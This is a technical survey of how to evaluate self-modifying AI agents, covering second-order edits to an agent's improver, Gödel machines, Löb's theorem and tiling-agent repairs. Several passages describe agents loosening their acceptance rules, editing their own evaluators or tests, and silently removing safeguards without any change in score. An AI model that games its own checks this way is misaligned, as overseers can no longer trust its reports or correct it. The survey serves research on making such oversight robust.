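# Evaluating changes an agent makes to its own improvement process

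## What a second-order change is, and why a task score does not measure it

A self-modifying agent is an AI system that can change its own code, instructions or learned weights and keep the changes for later use. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two early versions of the idea. The mathematician I. J. Good speculated in 1966 about machines that design better machines, and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1987 learning systems that generate and test modified versions of themselves. Researchers now call it recursive self-improvement when a system gets better at improving itself as well as at its tasks. Most of the literature under that name is very recent. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports that a search for the phrase in October 2026 found 173 preprints, 153 of them from that year.

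*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 classification, which separates weak from strong recursive self-improvement. A weak system raises its performance within a fixed framework, while a strong one improves its capacity to improve. An ordinary performance test can measure weak self-improvement, but strong self-improvement is much harder to measure because a change to how a system improves itself may leave its current performance unchanged.

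### Agents, harnesses and tasks

Most current examples are language-model agents. A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop where it calls a tool, reads the result, perhaps changes a file, and chooses its next step, often over many turns. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives this ability to act and adapt as the reason agents are harder to evaluate than single answers. The prompts, code, tools and memory around the model make up the harness. Ren and colleagues use "scaffold" for the whole structure around the model, while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses it only for the instructions and tools the model works from. A harness is mostly text files, so an agent that can write code can rewrite its own harness. Changing the model's weights is slower and requires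 a training run.

When experimenters score an agent on a set of tasks, it matters what else they use those tasks for. Training tasks supply the experience from which a system learns. Scores on validation tasks determine which candidate edits are kept. Held-out tasks are used for neither purpose. In a typical procedure, which *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) calls offline evaluation, experimenters let the system improve on training tasks, switch off further updates, and then score it on held-out tasks.

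Scoring the agent on held-out tasks guards against mistaking lucky validation scores for improvement. Chen and colleagues consider a loop that tries 99 candidate edits, none better than the starting version, and accepts each one that beats the best validation score so far. If the measurement errors are independent, the loop accepts 4.2 edits on average, and its validation score rises by about 2.5 standard deviations of the measurement error even though the agent has not improved. An outside test is stricter than held-out tasks because the agent can neither read nor edit the tasks or the scoring.

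### The task part and the improver

It helps to split a self-modifying agent in two. The task part, T, is the code, text or weights the agent uses while doing a task. The improver, I, is the part that produces and judges edits. The improver in turn has a proposer, which searches for and writes candidate edits, and a checker, which criticises and scores them and keeps those that meet a stated condition, the acceptance rule. One round then looks like this:

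(T, I) → (T′, I′)

The agent attempts some tasks with T. The proposer reads the records and writes a candidate, which the checker accepts or rejects. An accepted edit to T is a first-order change and leaves I′ equal to I. An accepted edit to the improver is a second-order change and affects every later round. A single edit can be both a first-order and a second-order change.

Other researchers make the same distinction in different terms. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates capability-level updates, which change what a robot uses to act, from meta-level updates, which change its improvement procedure. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) expresses the distinction as two equations. In the first, the current improver turns experience into a new learner. In the second, a revision step turns the current improver into a new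 one. The loop becomes recursive when the new improver is used in the first equation to produce the next update.

Whether a component belongs to the task part T or the improver I depends on how it is used, and Han and colleagues state explicitly that its form does not matter. A robot's world model, a learned predictor of what will follow an action, belongs to the task part when the robot plans with it and to the improver when it generates practice data for training. Not every change inside the improver is a second-order change. Changing the recipe for refitting a success detector would be one, but refitting the detector each night with the same recipe is, on Zhou and colleagues' account, just running the existing procedure.

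*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. Adding a corrected grasp to the training data repairs the skill, whereas changing the rule that selects which failed grasps need correcting affects how all later repairs are made.

Second-order edits can land in several places. An edit to the search changes where the proposer looks and how it generates candidates. It might, for instance, learn to locate the failing module before it rewrites a prompt. An edit to the critique changes what the checker looks for in a candidate, such as whether a fix for one task breaks another. Scoring can change through new tests or a new judge. Finally, there is the acceptance rule itself. *Self-Harness* (2026) accepts a candidate only if it improves the score on at least one of two groups of tasks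 without degrading the other. Deleting the words "without degrading the other" would be a tiny edit with a long reach. (The system's designers call one of the two groups held-out, but since it helps decide acceptance it serves as validation in the sense above.)

### Two different scores

The task score, J(T), is the measured success of a task part on a fixed set of tasks. The improver value needs more ingredients:

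V(I; T₀, n) = the expected value of J(Tₙ),

where Tₙ is the task part that results when improver I starts from T₀ and works for n rounds. Luo and colleagues score learning procedures in nearly the same way, by the learner that a procedure produces from a common starting learner under a fixed budget. The formula leaves one choice open, namely whether I may edit itself during the n rounds. Freezing it measures the improver as it stands, and letting it change also credits it with its successors. Either will do, provided both sides of a comparison follow the same convention.

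Suppose an agent scores 60 and gains 1 point a round, and an edit produces a version that scores 57 but gains 2 points a round.

| | At the edit | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60 | 61 | 63 | 65 | 70 |
| Edited version | 57 | 59 | 63 | 67 | 77 |

Anyone who runs the benchmark only once, on the day of the edit, will reject the edited version. They would still reject it after two rounds, when it trails 61 to 62. In general, an edit that lowers the score by d points now and adds r points in each later round breaks even after d/r rounds, which here is 3/1 = 3.

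The seven-point lead after ten rounds understates the difference between the improvers because it compares whole versions. If the rates do not depend on the starting point, then with the old task part V(I; 60, 10) is 70 and V(I′; 60, 10) is 80, a difference of ten points. If the two parts can be separated cleanly, the best choice is to keep the new improver and discard the new task part, an option that ranking versions by their scores would not reveal.

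Assuming steady gains is a simplification. *MetaRSI / RSI2*, a 2026 paper on meta-recursive self-improvement, took one released system, produced by a first term (one full run of improvement), and continued it under two improvers, the original and an updated one. In the second term, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. Over five terms, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7 points, but the gain per term shrank to 1.4 points with the update and 0.7 without it.

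Shrinking gains can change the outcome of the toy example. If both rates halve every round, the old version approaches 62 and the edited version approaches 61, so the edited version never catches up. The edited version's improver is still better, because from a common start of 60 it would approach 64, compared with 62 for the old improver.

### An edit that only loosens the checker

An edit can relax the acceptance rule and change nothing else. The task part is then the same as before, so the true task score is unchanged, and no task benchmark run at that point could distinguish the edited agent from the original. The harm appears in later rounds. Suppose the agent starts at 60 and the proposer offers one candidate a round, which is equally likely to raise or lower the true score by 2 points. With a strict checker that rejects only the harmful candidates, the agent gains 1 point a round on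 average and reaches an expected 70 after ten rounds. With a checker that accepts everything, the agent gains nothing on average, and its expected score stays at 60.

The framework in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) accepts any new version that runs. It has no validation set and never compares the new score with the old one, which its designers list among its drawbacks. Stricter checkers also accept some edits that are not improvements. According to *SAGE* (2026), a checker that only compares total scores on a small, noisy validation set may keep edits that scored higher by luck. In the experiments of *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), up to 20.7% of the edits that existing evaluation frameworks promoted were not real improvements.

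A score can also miss the removal of a safeguard. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) records thirteen rounds of edits to the harness of a small language model. One accepted edit switched on a self-check that did nothing because its prompt file did not exist. Another silently removed a safeguard against repeated identical calls. The checker could not distinguish an edit that did nothing from one that had a neutral effect. These edits were to the task part, but an edit that relaxed the acceptance rule would pass such a checker just as easily, because it would not immediately change the score.

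### Why the improver value is hard to measure

The most obvious difficulty is delay. A second-order change affects only the edits the agent makes afterward, so an evaluator has to run the improver and wait for those edits before measuring the effect.

V depends on the starting point, the number of rounds and, through J, the tasks. Chen and colleagues show how badly different starting points can distort a comparison between improvers. Suppose two states of an agent, A and B, both score zero, and any improver gains 0.1 on average from A and 0.8 from B. If a run uses the old improver at A and the edited one at B, the edited improver seems to be worth 0.7 more, although the two are equally good. Matching the starting scores does not remove this problem, so both improvers have to start from the same state of the agent.

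An agent that is good at a task may not be good at modifying itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Hyperagents* that an agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at modifying its own code. The link is uncertain even for coding agents. In one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself, better agents did not make better edits, according to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026).

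Budget is easy to overlook. An improver that gains 2 points a round may be making twice as many model calls as the old one, which might do as well with the same number. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that equal numbers of candidates do not guarantee equal resource use. Among 26 studies that claimed a better improver, Chen and colleagues found only 4 that compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting points and with the same budget.

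Task scores are also noisy. A benchmark of 100 independent pass-or-fail tasks measures a score near 60 with a standard error of about 5 points. Adding tasks reduces this error but not the luck in what the proposer comes up with, because a whole run of n rounds yields only one Tₙ. In the earlier example, even if J were measured perfectly, the loose checker would finish ahead of the strict one a quarter of the time when each gets one independent run of one round. With runs of ten rounds, it would still finish ahead in about 6 comparisons out of 100. Averaging out this luck takes repeated runs of n rounds each. Of the 90 studies in Chen and colleagues' main sample, 66 reported a single run or did not state how many they ran.

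The last difficulty arises only with edits to the checker, because the edited checker may also do the scoring. In ten rounds the loose checker accepts ten edits and the strict checker about five, so by its own count the loose one produces about twice as many improvements. If a checker becomes more lenient, scores rise even when the work stays the same. Zhou and colleagues have an evaluator outside the system judge any change to the verification stage, because a stage that judges its own changes could learn to satisfy its own standard without getting better. Chen and colleagues counted 14 studies in which the system changed its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and 8 of these reported no fixed external reference governing the changes.

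### Adding a level above the improver

Adding a second improver, M, to edit I does not remove the problem, even if people write M and nobody changes it. M's edits to I are second-order changes, and M needs some way to tell the good ones from the bad. M's own worth is the expected V of the improvers it produces, which takes longer to observe and has every difficulty described above. If M turns out to be poor, something must improve M. Zhang and colleagues say that such an extra level "merely shifts the issue upward" and leads to an infinite regress.

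A system with a fixed top level can still be useful. Han and colleagues count a system as recursive when it rewrites its own reward code and trains with the result, even if the program that writes the code never changes. But the fixed top level limits what the system can achieve. The alternative is to let the improver edit itself. *Gödel Agent* (2024) formally distinguishes an ordinary meta-learning agent, which updates its policy with a fixed learning algorithm, from a self-referential agent, which updates both the policy and the algorithm. Self-reference removes the need for a hierarchy of levels, but the system must then use its current checker to decide whether to replace that checker. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine addresses this problem by making a rewrite only after proving that it is useful.

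## Accepting only edits proved to be useful: the Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) named this proof-based design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed formal statements that refer to themselves. Proof is an appealing way to judge second-order changes because a machine that can prove the consequences of an edit to its improver does not have to wait for later edits to observe them.

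### The machine and its axioms

The machine runs on a computer that works in discrete steps, from 1 to L. At step t, the computer's memory is in state s(t) and the environment is in state Env(t). The memory holds inputs from the environment, outputs to it, a clock and the software, p. At the start, p contains two programs that run side by side. The first is a problem solver, the task part, which acts on the environment and earns rewards. It could be any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The second is a proof searcher, which looks for useful rewrites and forms the improver together with the routine that checks its results. The machine may rewrite both the task part and the improver.

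The designer supplies a utility function, u:

u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(L) | s, Env ]

Here t is the present step, r(t) is the reward at that step, and E_μ is the expected value given the present states s and Env, where μ is the probability distribution that governs how the environment responds. Both μ and L may be unknown to the machine, except that μ belongs to a stated set of possibilities. The function u is the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life. Schmidhuber also allows other functions, such as one based on the worst case.

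The proof searcher starts from axioms that the designer writes into the initial software. Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory. One might be that the instruction pointer goes up by one at every step unless a jump flag is set. Reward axioms assign values to certain inputs and penalties to outputs and computation, including proof search. Environment axioms restrict how inputs can depend on earlier outputs. The remaining axioms cover arithmetic and probability, the utility function, and the initial contents of the memory, including the software itself. Including the software is not circular, because a program can contain a routine that prints the whole program.

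To find proofs, the searcher tests proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs. A technique can add an axiom to the current proof, apply an inference rule to two earlier theorems, delete a theorem, or record as a fact what it has just read from memory. It can also name a candidate rewrite and request a check. Only these six instructions affect a proof, and none can insert an invalid step.

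The searcher divides its time according to a probability P(w) assigned to each technique w, with shorter techniques getting higher probabilities. In phase i, every technique with P(w) of at least 2^−i runs for up to 2^i · P(w) steps. A technique that needs f steps to produce its proof therefore succeeds after roughly f/P(w) steps of the whole search. Schmidhuber calls this search optimal in its order of complexity, because the factor 1/P(w) does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. The factor can still be enormous. In a language with 10 instructions, a technique 20 instructions long has a P(w) of 10^−20. A computer running a billion steps a second needs about 3,000 years for 10^20 steps, which makes the initial proof searcher an obvious target for a second-order edit.

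### The target theorem and the switch

A candidate rewrite is a program called switchprog. Before running it, the machine must prove a statement of this form, the target theorem:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

The switchbit is a bit in memory that starts at 0. If it is 1 at time t₁, the machine hands control to switchprog, and if it is 0, the machine keeps running its current software p. The symbol ⊕ means "with this change", so s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1) is the state of the memory at time t₁ with the bit set to 1 and everything else unchanged. The left side is the expected reward from t₁ onward if the machine switches, and the right side is the expected reward if it keeps running p, including p's search for other rewrites.

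The time t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. When a proof technique calls for a check, a routine tests whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem and whether enough time remains before t₁. If both are true, it sets the bit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and starts switchprog. There is no other way to set the bit or start switchprog.

Once running, switchprog may rewrite everything except the parts of memory reserved for the hardware, such as the clock. It may replace the proof searcher, the axioms, the checking routine or even the utility function. A new utility function must be worth adopting according to the old one, so the machine cannot adopt one merely because it assigns everything a huge value.

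### One criterion for both kinds of edit

The target theorem only compares two futures, so it treats first-order and second-order changes the same way. The value of the future with the edit includes the rewards from any better rewrites the edit helps the proof searcher find, as well as the losses from any bad edits it lets through by making the checking routine less strict. An edit that only loosens the acceptance rule therefore fails. Schmidhuber describes this as a collapse of all meta-levels into one, because a proof that an edit is useful also proves that it is good for all the further self-modifications it affects.

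The utility u is close to the improver value V, but V is the expected task score after n rounds, while u adds up every reward along the way. In the earlier example, the unedited version scores 60 and gains 1 point a round, while the edited version scores 57, gains 2 and catches up after three rounds. If each version earns its score as a reward at the edit and again after every round, their totals are equal after six rounds, at 441 each. With ten rounds left, the machine should switch to the edited version, for a total of 737 instead of 715. With only five rounds left, it should not switch, because it would earn 372 instead of 375.

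The improver also has no value of its own under u. Schmidhuber considers an environment in which the machine earns the most by repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible. There the machine may delete its proof searcher, because the searcher only uses up time.

### What the optimality result is relative to

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem addresses the worry that a machine may miss a better rewrite by accepting the first useful one it finds. The right side of the target theorem is the value of continuing with p, which includes the value of finding and running any better rewrite that p would find later. So if the target theorem is true, switching now is worth more than waiting for whatever the searcher would produce next.

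Suppose 1,000 steps remain and the current software earns a reward of 1 per step. The searcher has found a program that earns 2 per step but does no further searching. If another 100 steps of searching would find a program that earns 3 per step, waiting is worth 100 + 900 × 3 = 2,800 and switching is worth 2,000, so the machine cannot prove the target theorem unless its axioms are wrong. If finding the better program would take 600 steps, waiting is worth only 600 + 400 × 3 = 1,800, so the first program qualifies.

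So "globally optimal" means better than leaving this particular searcher running, as measured by this utility function and given the machine's axioms and resources. It does not mean that switchprog is the best program anyone could write. The slower the searcher, the smaller the improvement a candidate needs to be accepted. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) also distinguishes proving an improvement in utility from proving that an agent can now solve a task that was out of reach with its available resources.

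### An edit that speeds up the proof search

Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, because installing the new code takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime.

Let R = 1,000,000 steps remain, and let the problem solver earn a = 1 a step. With the current searcher, the machine would need N = 400,000 more steps to find a rewrite that raises its earnings to b = 3 a step. A candidate edit takes c = 1,000 steps to install, during which the solver keeps earning, and then halves the remaining search time. The two sides of the target theorem are:

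- With the edit: a(c + N/2) + b(R − c − N/2) = 201,000 + 3 × 799,000 = 2,598,000
- Without it: aN + b(R − N) = 400,000 + 3 × 600,000 = 2,200,000

Subtracting the second from the first leaves the inequality that the machine has to prove:

(b − a)(N/2 − c) > 0

This holds if b is greater than a and N is greater than 2c, provided that both searches would finish before the machine's life ends. The machine only has to establish which side is larger, not the exact values. A benchmark run just after the edit would show no change, because the solver would still be earning 1 a step.

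To prove this inequality, the machine must show that the new subroutine returns the same results as the old one in less time, which is ordinary program verification. It must also show that the search has more than 2,000 steps left and will then succeed, which is harder because it requires predicting a search that has not happened. If the search would find nothing, the two sides are equal and the strict inequality fails. Schmidhuber offers a relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, that would accept such an edit.

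Finally, the machine must prove that b is greater than a. The natural argument is that the later rewrite will be useful because the machine will adopt it only after proving it useful. This argument requires the machine to trust its own proofs in general, but Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) examines this limit for self-modifying agents.

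### Where the method breaks

The Global Optimality Theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, that is, free of contradictions. For a rewrite to be useful in the world, the axioms must also be true. If an axiom puts a robot's battery life at ten hours and the battery lasts two, the machine can validly prove that a rewrite is useful when it would actually strand the robot. Schmidhuber notes that hardware makes errors and suggests a version in which theorems hold only with some probability. That version still needs correct axioms about the probabilities.

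The second weakness, which Schmidhuber accepts, is that the machine may be unable to find proofs for many useful edits. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove, and a machine with limited time and memory will also miss many proofs that exist. It has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable for any automatic checker that always reaches a verdict. They count a program as good if it halts and outputs 1 on a fixed input, and as bad otherwise. Given a bad program p, they construct a candidate q that runs the checker on the proposal to replace p with q. If the checker accepts, q outputs 0, and if it rejects, q outputs 1. Such a q exists by Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets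 a program use its own source code. Either verdict is therefore wrong, so no such checker can accept every improvement and reject everything else. A randomized checker that errs at most a third of the time is also impossible.

A checker that never accepts a bad edit must therefore reject some good ones, and the Gödel machine is designed to use this kind of checker. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Schmidhuber argues that a related result, Rice's theorem, covers infinite domains, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime. Moser and colleagues also find that the difficulty goes away when each evaluation has a fixed time limit and the number of candidates is finite, because a program can then simulate every candidate and find an improvement if there is one. But the improvement is in the time-limited score, and they construct a chain of edits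 in which every edit raises that score and lowers the true one.

People regularly adopt tools and methods because they worked in trials, without a proof that they will keep working, so Schmidhuber is too quick to argue that if a rewrite's utility has no proof, "then humans cannot do much either". A Gödel machine can also use trials, since it can record observations as theorems, but it needs axioms that let it draw conclusions about the future from those observations. The calculation becomes hopeless if the axioms allow for every computable environment, but axioms that allow for only a few may leave out the real one.

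Proving expected utility is much harder than proving a program correct, mainly because it requires axioms about more than the program itself. One can prove a sorting program correct from the rules of the programming language and a definition of "sorted". But a proof that a new prompt will make a coding agent more useful for the rest of its life would need axioms about what users will ask for, how their software will change and how the language model will respond. The model's weights could be included as axioms about the initial memory, but in practice one usually has to run the model to learn how it responds to a new prompt.

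Better theorem provers do not remove this difficulty. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) reports that Goedel-Architect, a hand-designed agent, solves 99.2% of the test problems in miniF2F, a set of competition-style mathematics problems written in the proof-checking language Lean. The paper's own agents rewrote their workflows and tools over 15 generations while the Lean verifier stayed fixed. Their changes included adding tools that catch references to nonexistent lemmas. Lean guarantees that each finished proof is correct, but it does not guarantee that a rewritten workflow will find more proofs, which is what a Gödel machine would have to prove.

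### Attempts to build and relax the design

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, worked on an implementation of the Gödel machine. He described its state in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His design has a Solver, a Searcher and a Scheduler that divides time between them, and the Searcher can modify all three. The programs run on Sleight, a virtual machine he built so that running code can inspect and change its own source, variables and call stack (the record of which routines are waiting for others to finish).

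Much of Steunebrink's work dealt with the timing of self-inspection. A program with full access to itself still has little control if it can examine itself only at two o'clock every morning. Sleight divides its operation into tiny blocks and can be interrupted between any two, which gave about 50 million chances to interrupt it each second on a desktop computer of the time. The process under inspection normally pauses, because a running program changes its own call stack each time it reads it. A process could seriously damage itself, but it could not crash the virtual machine.

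Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved, but he still had work to do on the proofs. He was still encoding the rules by which the system runs inside a program that the system itself was running, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would handle statements about running code that contained the prover and had limited resources. The interview reports no case in which the machine proved a target theorem and rewrote itself, so this work showed that the system could make self-modifications safely, but not yet that it could judge them.

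Steunebrink said he was also working on a system that gives up proof, to hedge his bets. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013), a report co-authored by Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, assumes that a real system never has enough knowledge or resources, and concludes that one can expect its best effort but not optimal behavior. The architecture it describes, AERA, starts with a little code written by its designers and builds models of its environment and itself from experience. It adds components as it runs and drops those that perform poorly. A prototype learned to hold a real-time multimodal dialogue with people by observing such dialogues.

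AERA can act on a pattern it has seen without deriving it from axioms, which makes it far more practical than a Gödel machine in a changing environment. However, it has no equivalent of the target theorem. Poor results can reveal a bad component, but a change to the learning process is harder to judge this way because its effects are spread over everything the system learns afterward. The dialogue prototype shows that AERA learned a difficult task, but not that it became better at learning. Nivel and colleagues also prevent AERA from rewriting how it manages its motivations, so that it cannot remove the constraints its designers imposed. A Gödel machine has no such restriction and relies on its current utility function to reject harmful replacements.

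Several recent systems named after the Gödel machine use evidence instead of proof. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) calls the proof requirement "impractical" and tests new versions in experiments. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical certificate. The Huxley Gödel Machine estimates the long-term promise of a version's descendants with a measure called clade-metaproductivity.

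### A claimed equivalence with introspective programs

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, claim to recover the original guarantee in a different way. They define an introspective self-improvement program, which simulates its own source code for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and writes a modified version of itself. They then prove that a class of these programs is equivalent to the class of Gödel machines, so the global optimality result carries over. Equivalence here means that matching programs start from the same code, make the same sequence of rewrites and behave the same way between rewrites.

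The equivalence depends on first replacing the program's evaluator with a check for a valid proof of Schmidhuber's target theorem, replacing its modifier with Schmidhuber's proof searcher, and adding the axioms and the utility function. The modified program and the Gödel machine then accept the same rewrites by definition. The result shows that a Gödel machine can be expressed as an introspective program, but it gives no guarantee for introspective programs that evaluate their edits with a benchmark or a language model's opinion. The optimality proof also relies on the axioms' consistency to infer that a proved comparison of utilities is true, so false axioms remain a problem. The utility function counts time, but the definition of equivalence does not compare how long the two systems take, even though simulating a program is slower than running it.

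The paper does not claim that today's language models meet its conditions. It attributes only "quasi-introspection" to them, because there is no evidence that they can fully access their own workings or modify them at will.

If a program can rewrite all of its source code, it can rewrite any rule stored there, along with the evaluator that enforces the rule. In the same paper, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that a rule is unconditionally safe only if it is enforced by something the program cannot write to, such as separate hardware or an external runtime. A Gödel machine keeps its axioms in rewritable memory, so they stay intact only as long as its current checker rejects every edit that would corrupt them.

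## Trusting a replacement checker: Löb's theorem and checkers verified by their predecessors

To justify switching to a faster proof searcher, a Gödel machine has to trust proofs it has not yet found. It therefore needs a general premise that whatever its later checker proves is true. Any agent that acts only on proof needs such a premise before it can install a new checker, because the new checker will evaluate candidates that do not exist yet.

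Fallenstein and Soares study the problem in a simplified agent. It has a safe default action, which could be doing nothing. A proposer may suggest another action, a, together with a formal proof that

EU(a) ≥ EU(default)

where EU is expected utility. If the checker finds the proof valid, the agent does a. Otherwise it does the default. Installing a successor is just another action, so it has to pass the same test.

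An onlooker can see why this agent should do at least as well as its default. Either it took the default, or it had a proof that the alternative was at least as good. The second case assumes that the agent's proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Now suppose the agent considers installing a successor of the same design. To justify this, it has to repeat the onlooker's argument as a formal proof, which means proving, for every statement φ of the relevant kind:

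if the successor proves φ, then φ is true

The agent could avoid this general premise by working out what the successor would do in every situation and checking each action separately. But Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that an agent that could do this would already know all of its successor's choices, so the successor would be no smarter than the agent. This is called the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who emphasized how hard it is for people to predict what smarter agents will do. Programmers might verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but an artificial general running a whole war is supposed to find strategies they did not foresee.

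Fallenstein and Soares call reasoning about smarter successors in such abstract terms "Vingean reflection". The abstract of their 2015 report is reproduced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New report* (2015). In it, they note that expected utility maximization, the usual model of a rational agent, does not reflect the Vingean principle. They study formal proof instead because they consider it the best available model of abstract reasoning, although they doubt that real agents would base their behavior entirely on it.

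### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a formal system can hardly ever prove the premise about itself. Let S be a system with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. Löb's theorem is:

If S proves "if S proves φ, then φ", then S proves φ.

So S can prove that its proofs of φ are trustworthy only when it can already prove φ.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to its own provability. Gödel's methods make it possible to write L so that S proves it equivalent to "if S proves L, then φ". Assume that S proves "if S proves φ, then φ". One can then reason as follows inside S:

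1. Suppose S proves L. Then S also proves the equivalent sentence, "if S proves L, then φ".
2. Checking a proof is mechanical, so S also proves "S proves L".
3. From these two results, S proves φ.
4. By the assumption, φ is true.

These steps establish "if S proves L, then φ", which is equivalent to L. So S has now proved L without any supposition. S can then prove that it proves L, and φ follows.

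If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, then "if S proves φ, then φ" means that S never proves 0 = 1, i.e. that S is consistent. Löb's theorem then implies that a system that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

If the designers of the simplified agent add the missing premise as an axiom for every φ and give the successor the same system, the system becomes inconsistent and proves everything, including that every action is at least as good as the successor's default. Any action would then pass the test. If they instead leave the axiom out and use ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the agent cannot use the onlooker's argument to justify installing any successor that also uses ZFC, even an exact copy of itself. This second difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle.

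Fallenstein and Soares find that Löb's theorem affects Gödel machines too. A Gödel machine has to prove that a rewrite is better than continuing unchanged. If it continues unchanged, it keeps using a checker whose consistency it cannot prove. An inconsistent checker could approve any policy, including, by luck, the best one. Since the machine cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that the rewrite is strictly better.

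### The procrastination paradox

Too much trust in a successor can also make an agent fail, so adding trust doesn't simply remove the obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that a certain button gets pressed at some point, by anyone or anything. At each step it can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Either way the goal is achieved, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so the agent never presses the button.

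An agent that uses ZFC avoids this paradox because of the Löbian obstacle. It cannot prove that waiting is acceptable, so it takes its default action, pressing the button. A good repair therefore has to let the agent trust a successor enough to build it, but not so much that the agent puts off its task forever.

### Repairs and their costs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analyzed the obstacle in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. A property of an agent "tiles" if every later generation of successors keeps it. In the simplest repair they discuss, each generation uses a slightly weaker formal system than its parent. Let S₀ be ZFC, let S₁ be ZFC plus the axiom that whatever S₀ proves is true, let S₂ add the same axiom about S₁, and so on. An agent that uses S₇ can prove that a successor using S₆ is trustworthy.

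This allows seven rewrites, after which the agent is using S₀ and cannot justify another by the same argument. An agent that started from S₁₀₀₀ and rewrote itself every minute would still reach S₀ in less than 17 hours. The arrangement is also awkward for a self-improving agent, because each successor can prove less than its parent.

In 2013, Fallenstein found a way to avoid running out of rewrites. He constructed an infinite sequence of sound systems in which each can trust the next, but only about statements that some checkable condition holds at every time. One example is "the AI has not destroyed the world by time t", asserted for all t. If this were false, the events up to some particular time would show it.

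Comparisons of expected utility can also take this form if later rewards count for less, so that the total possible reward is finite. Suppose that the weights on successive steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and that the reward at each step is at most 1. After ten steps, all later rewards together are worth at most 1/1,024. The claim that a new plan is at least as good as the default then becomes the claim that, for every pair of finite horizons, the new plan's reward up to the first horizon, plus the most it could still earn afterward, is at least the default's reward up to the second. This repair does not cover a claim such as "the button will eventually be pressed", which no finite record could refute, and it requires utilities that a program can compute.

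A different approach changes what the agent has to prove. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds a predicate for "assertible", which is weaker than "true", to build systems that can affirm their own soundness in this weaker sense. For self-modifying machines, however, the paper proposes letting the new agent think but not act. In practice, this could mean limiting which parts of its source code the machine may rewrite.

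*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead weakens the logic of belief so that Löb's theorem can no longer be derived. Its agents have consistent beliefs but do not always know whether they know something, so they lack the kind of self-inspection used in step 2 of Löb's proof. This describes people reasonably well, but a program that checks proofs can confirm that it has checked one, and it is hard to see how it could use this repair without giving up that ability.

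*Vingean Reflection*, a report from a MIRI workshop, calls the existing solutions "by no means satisfactory", even though they handle both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. MIRI also reported that a project led by Ramana Kumar to implement reflection in the theorem prover HOL was progressing slowly because of rough edges in HOL.

### Is the obstacle an artefact of formal logic?

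Real agents mostly weigh evidence and seldom prove anything, so the obstacle may come from the formal model rather than from self-modification. Hibbard (2014) objects that an agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. This seems right, since the agent has to get its axioms about the environment from observation.

Fallenstein and Soares largely agree about the environment. They expect agents to use formal logic more narrowly, to reach very high confidence about the source code of a future version. They note that engineers already use formal methods for autopilot software. An agent needs this kind of confidence to make a long series of edits. If each edit independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining the checker, an agent that makes 10,000 edits has a 63% chance of ruining it at least once. It would take a very large number of tests to show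 that the risk per edit was even that low.

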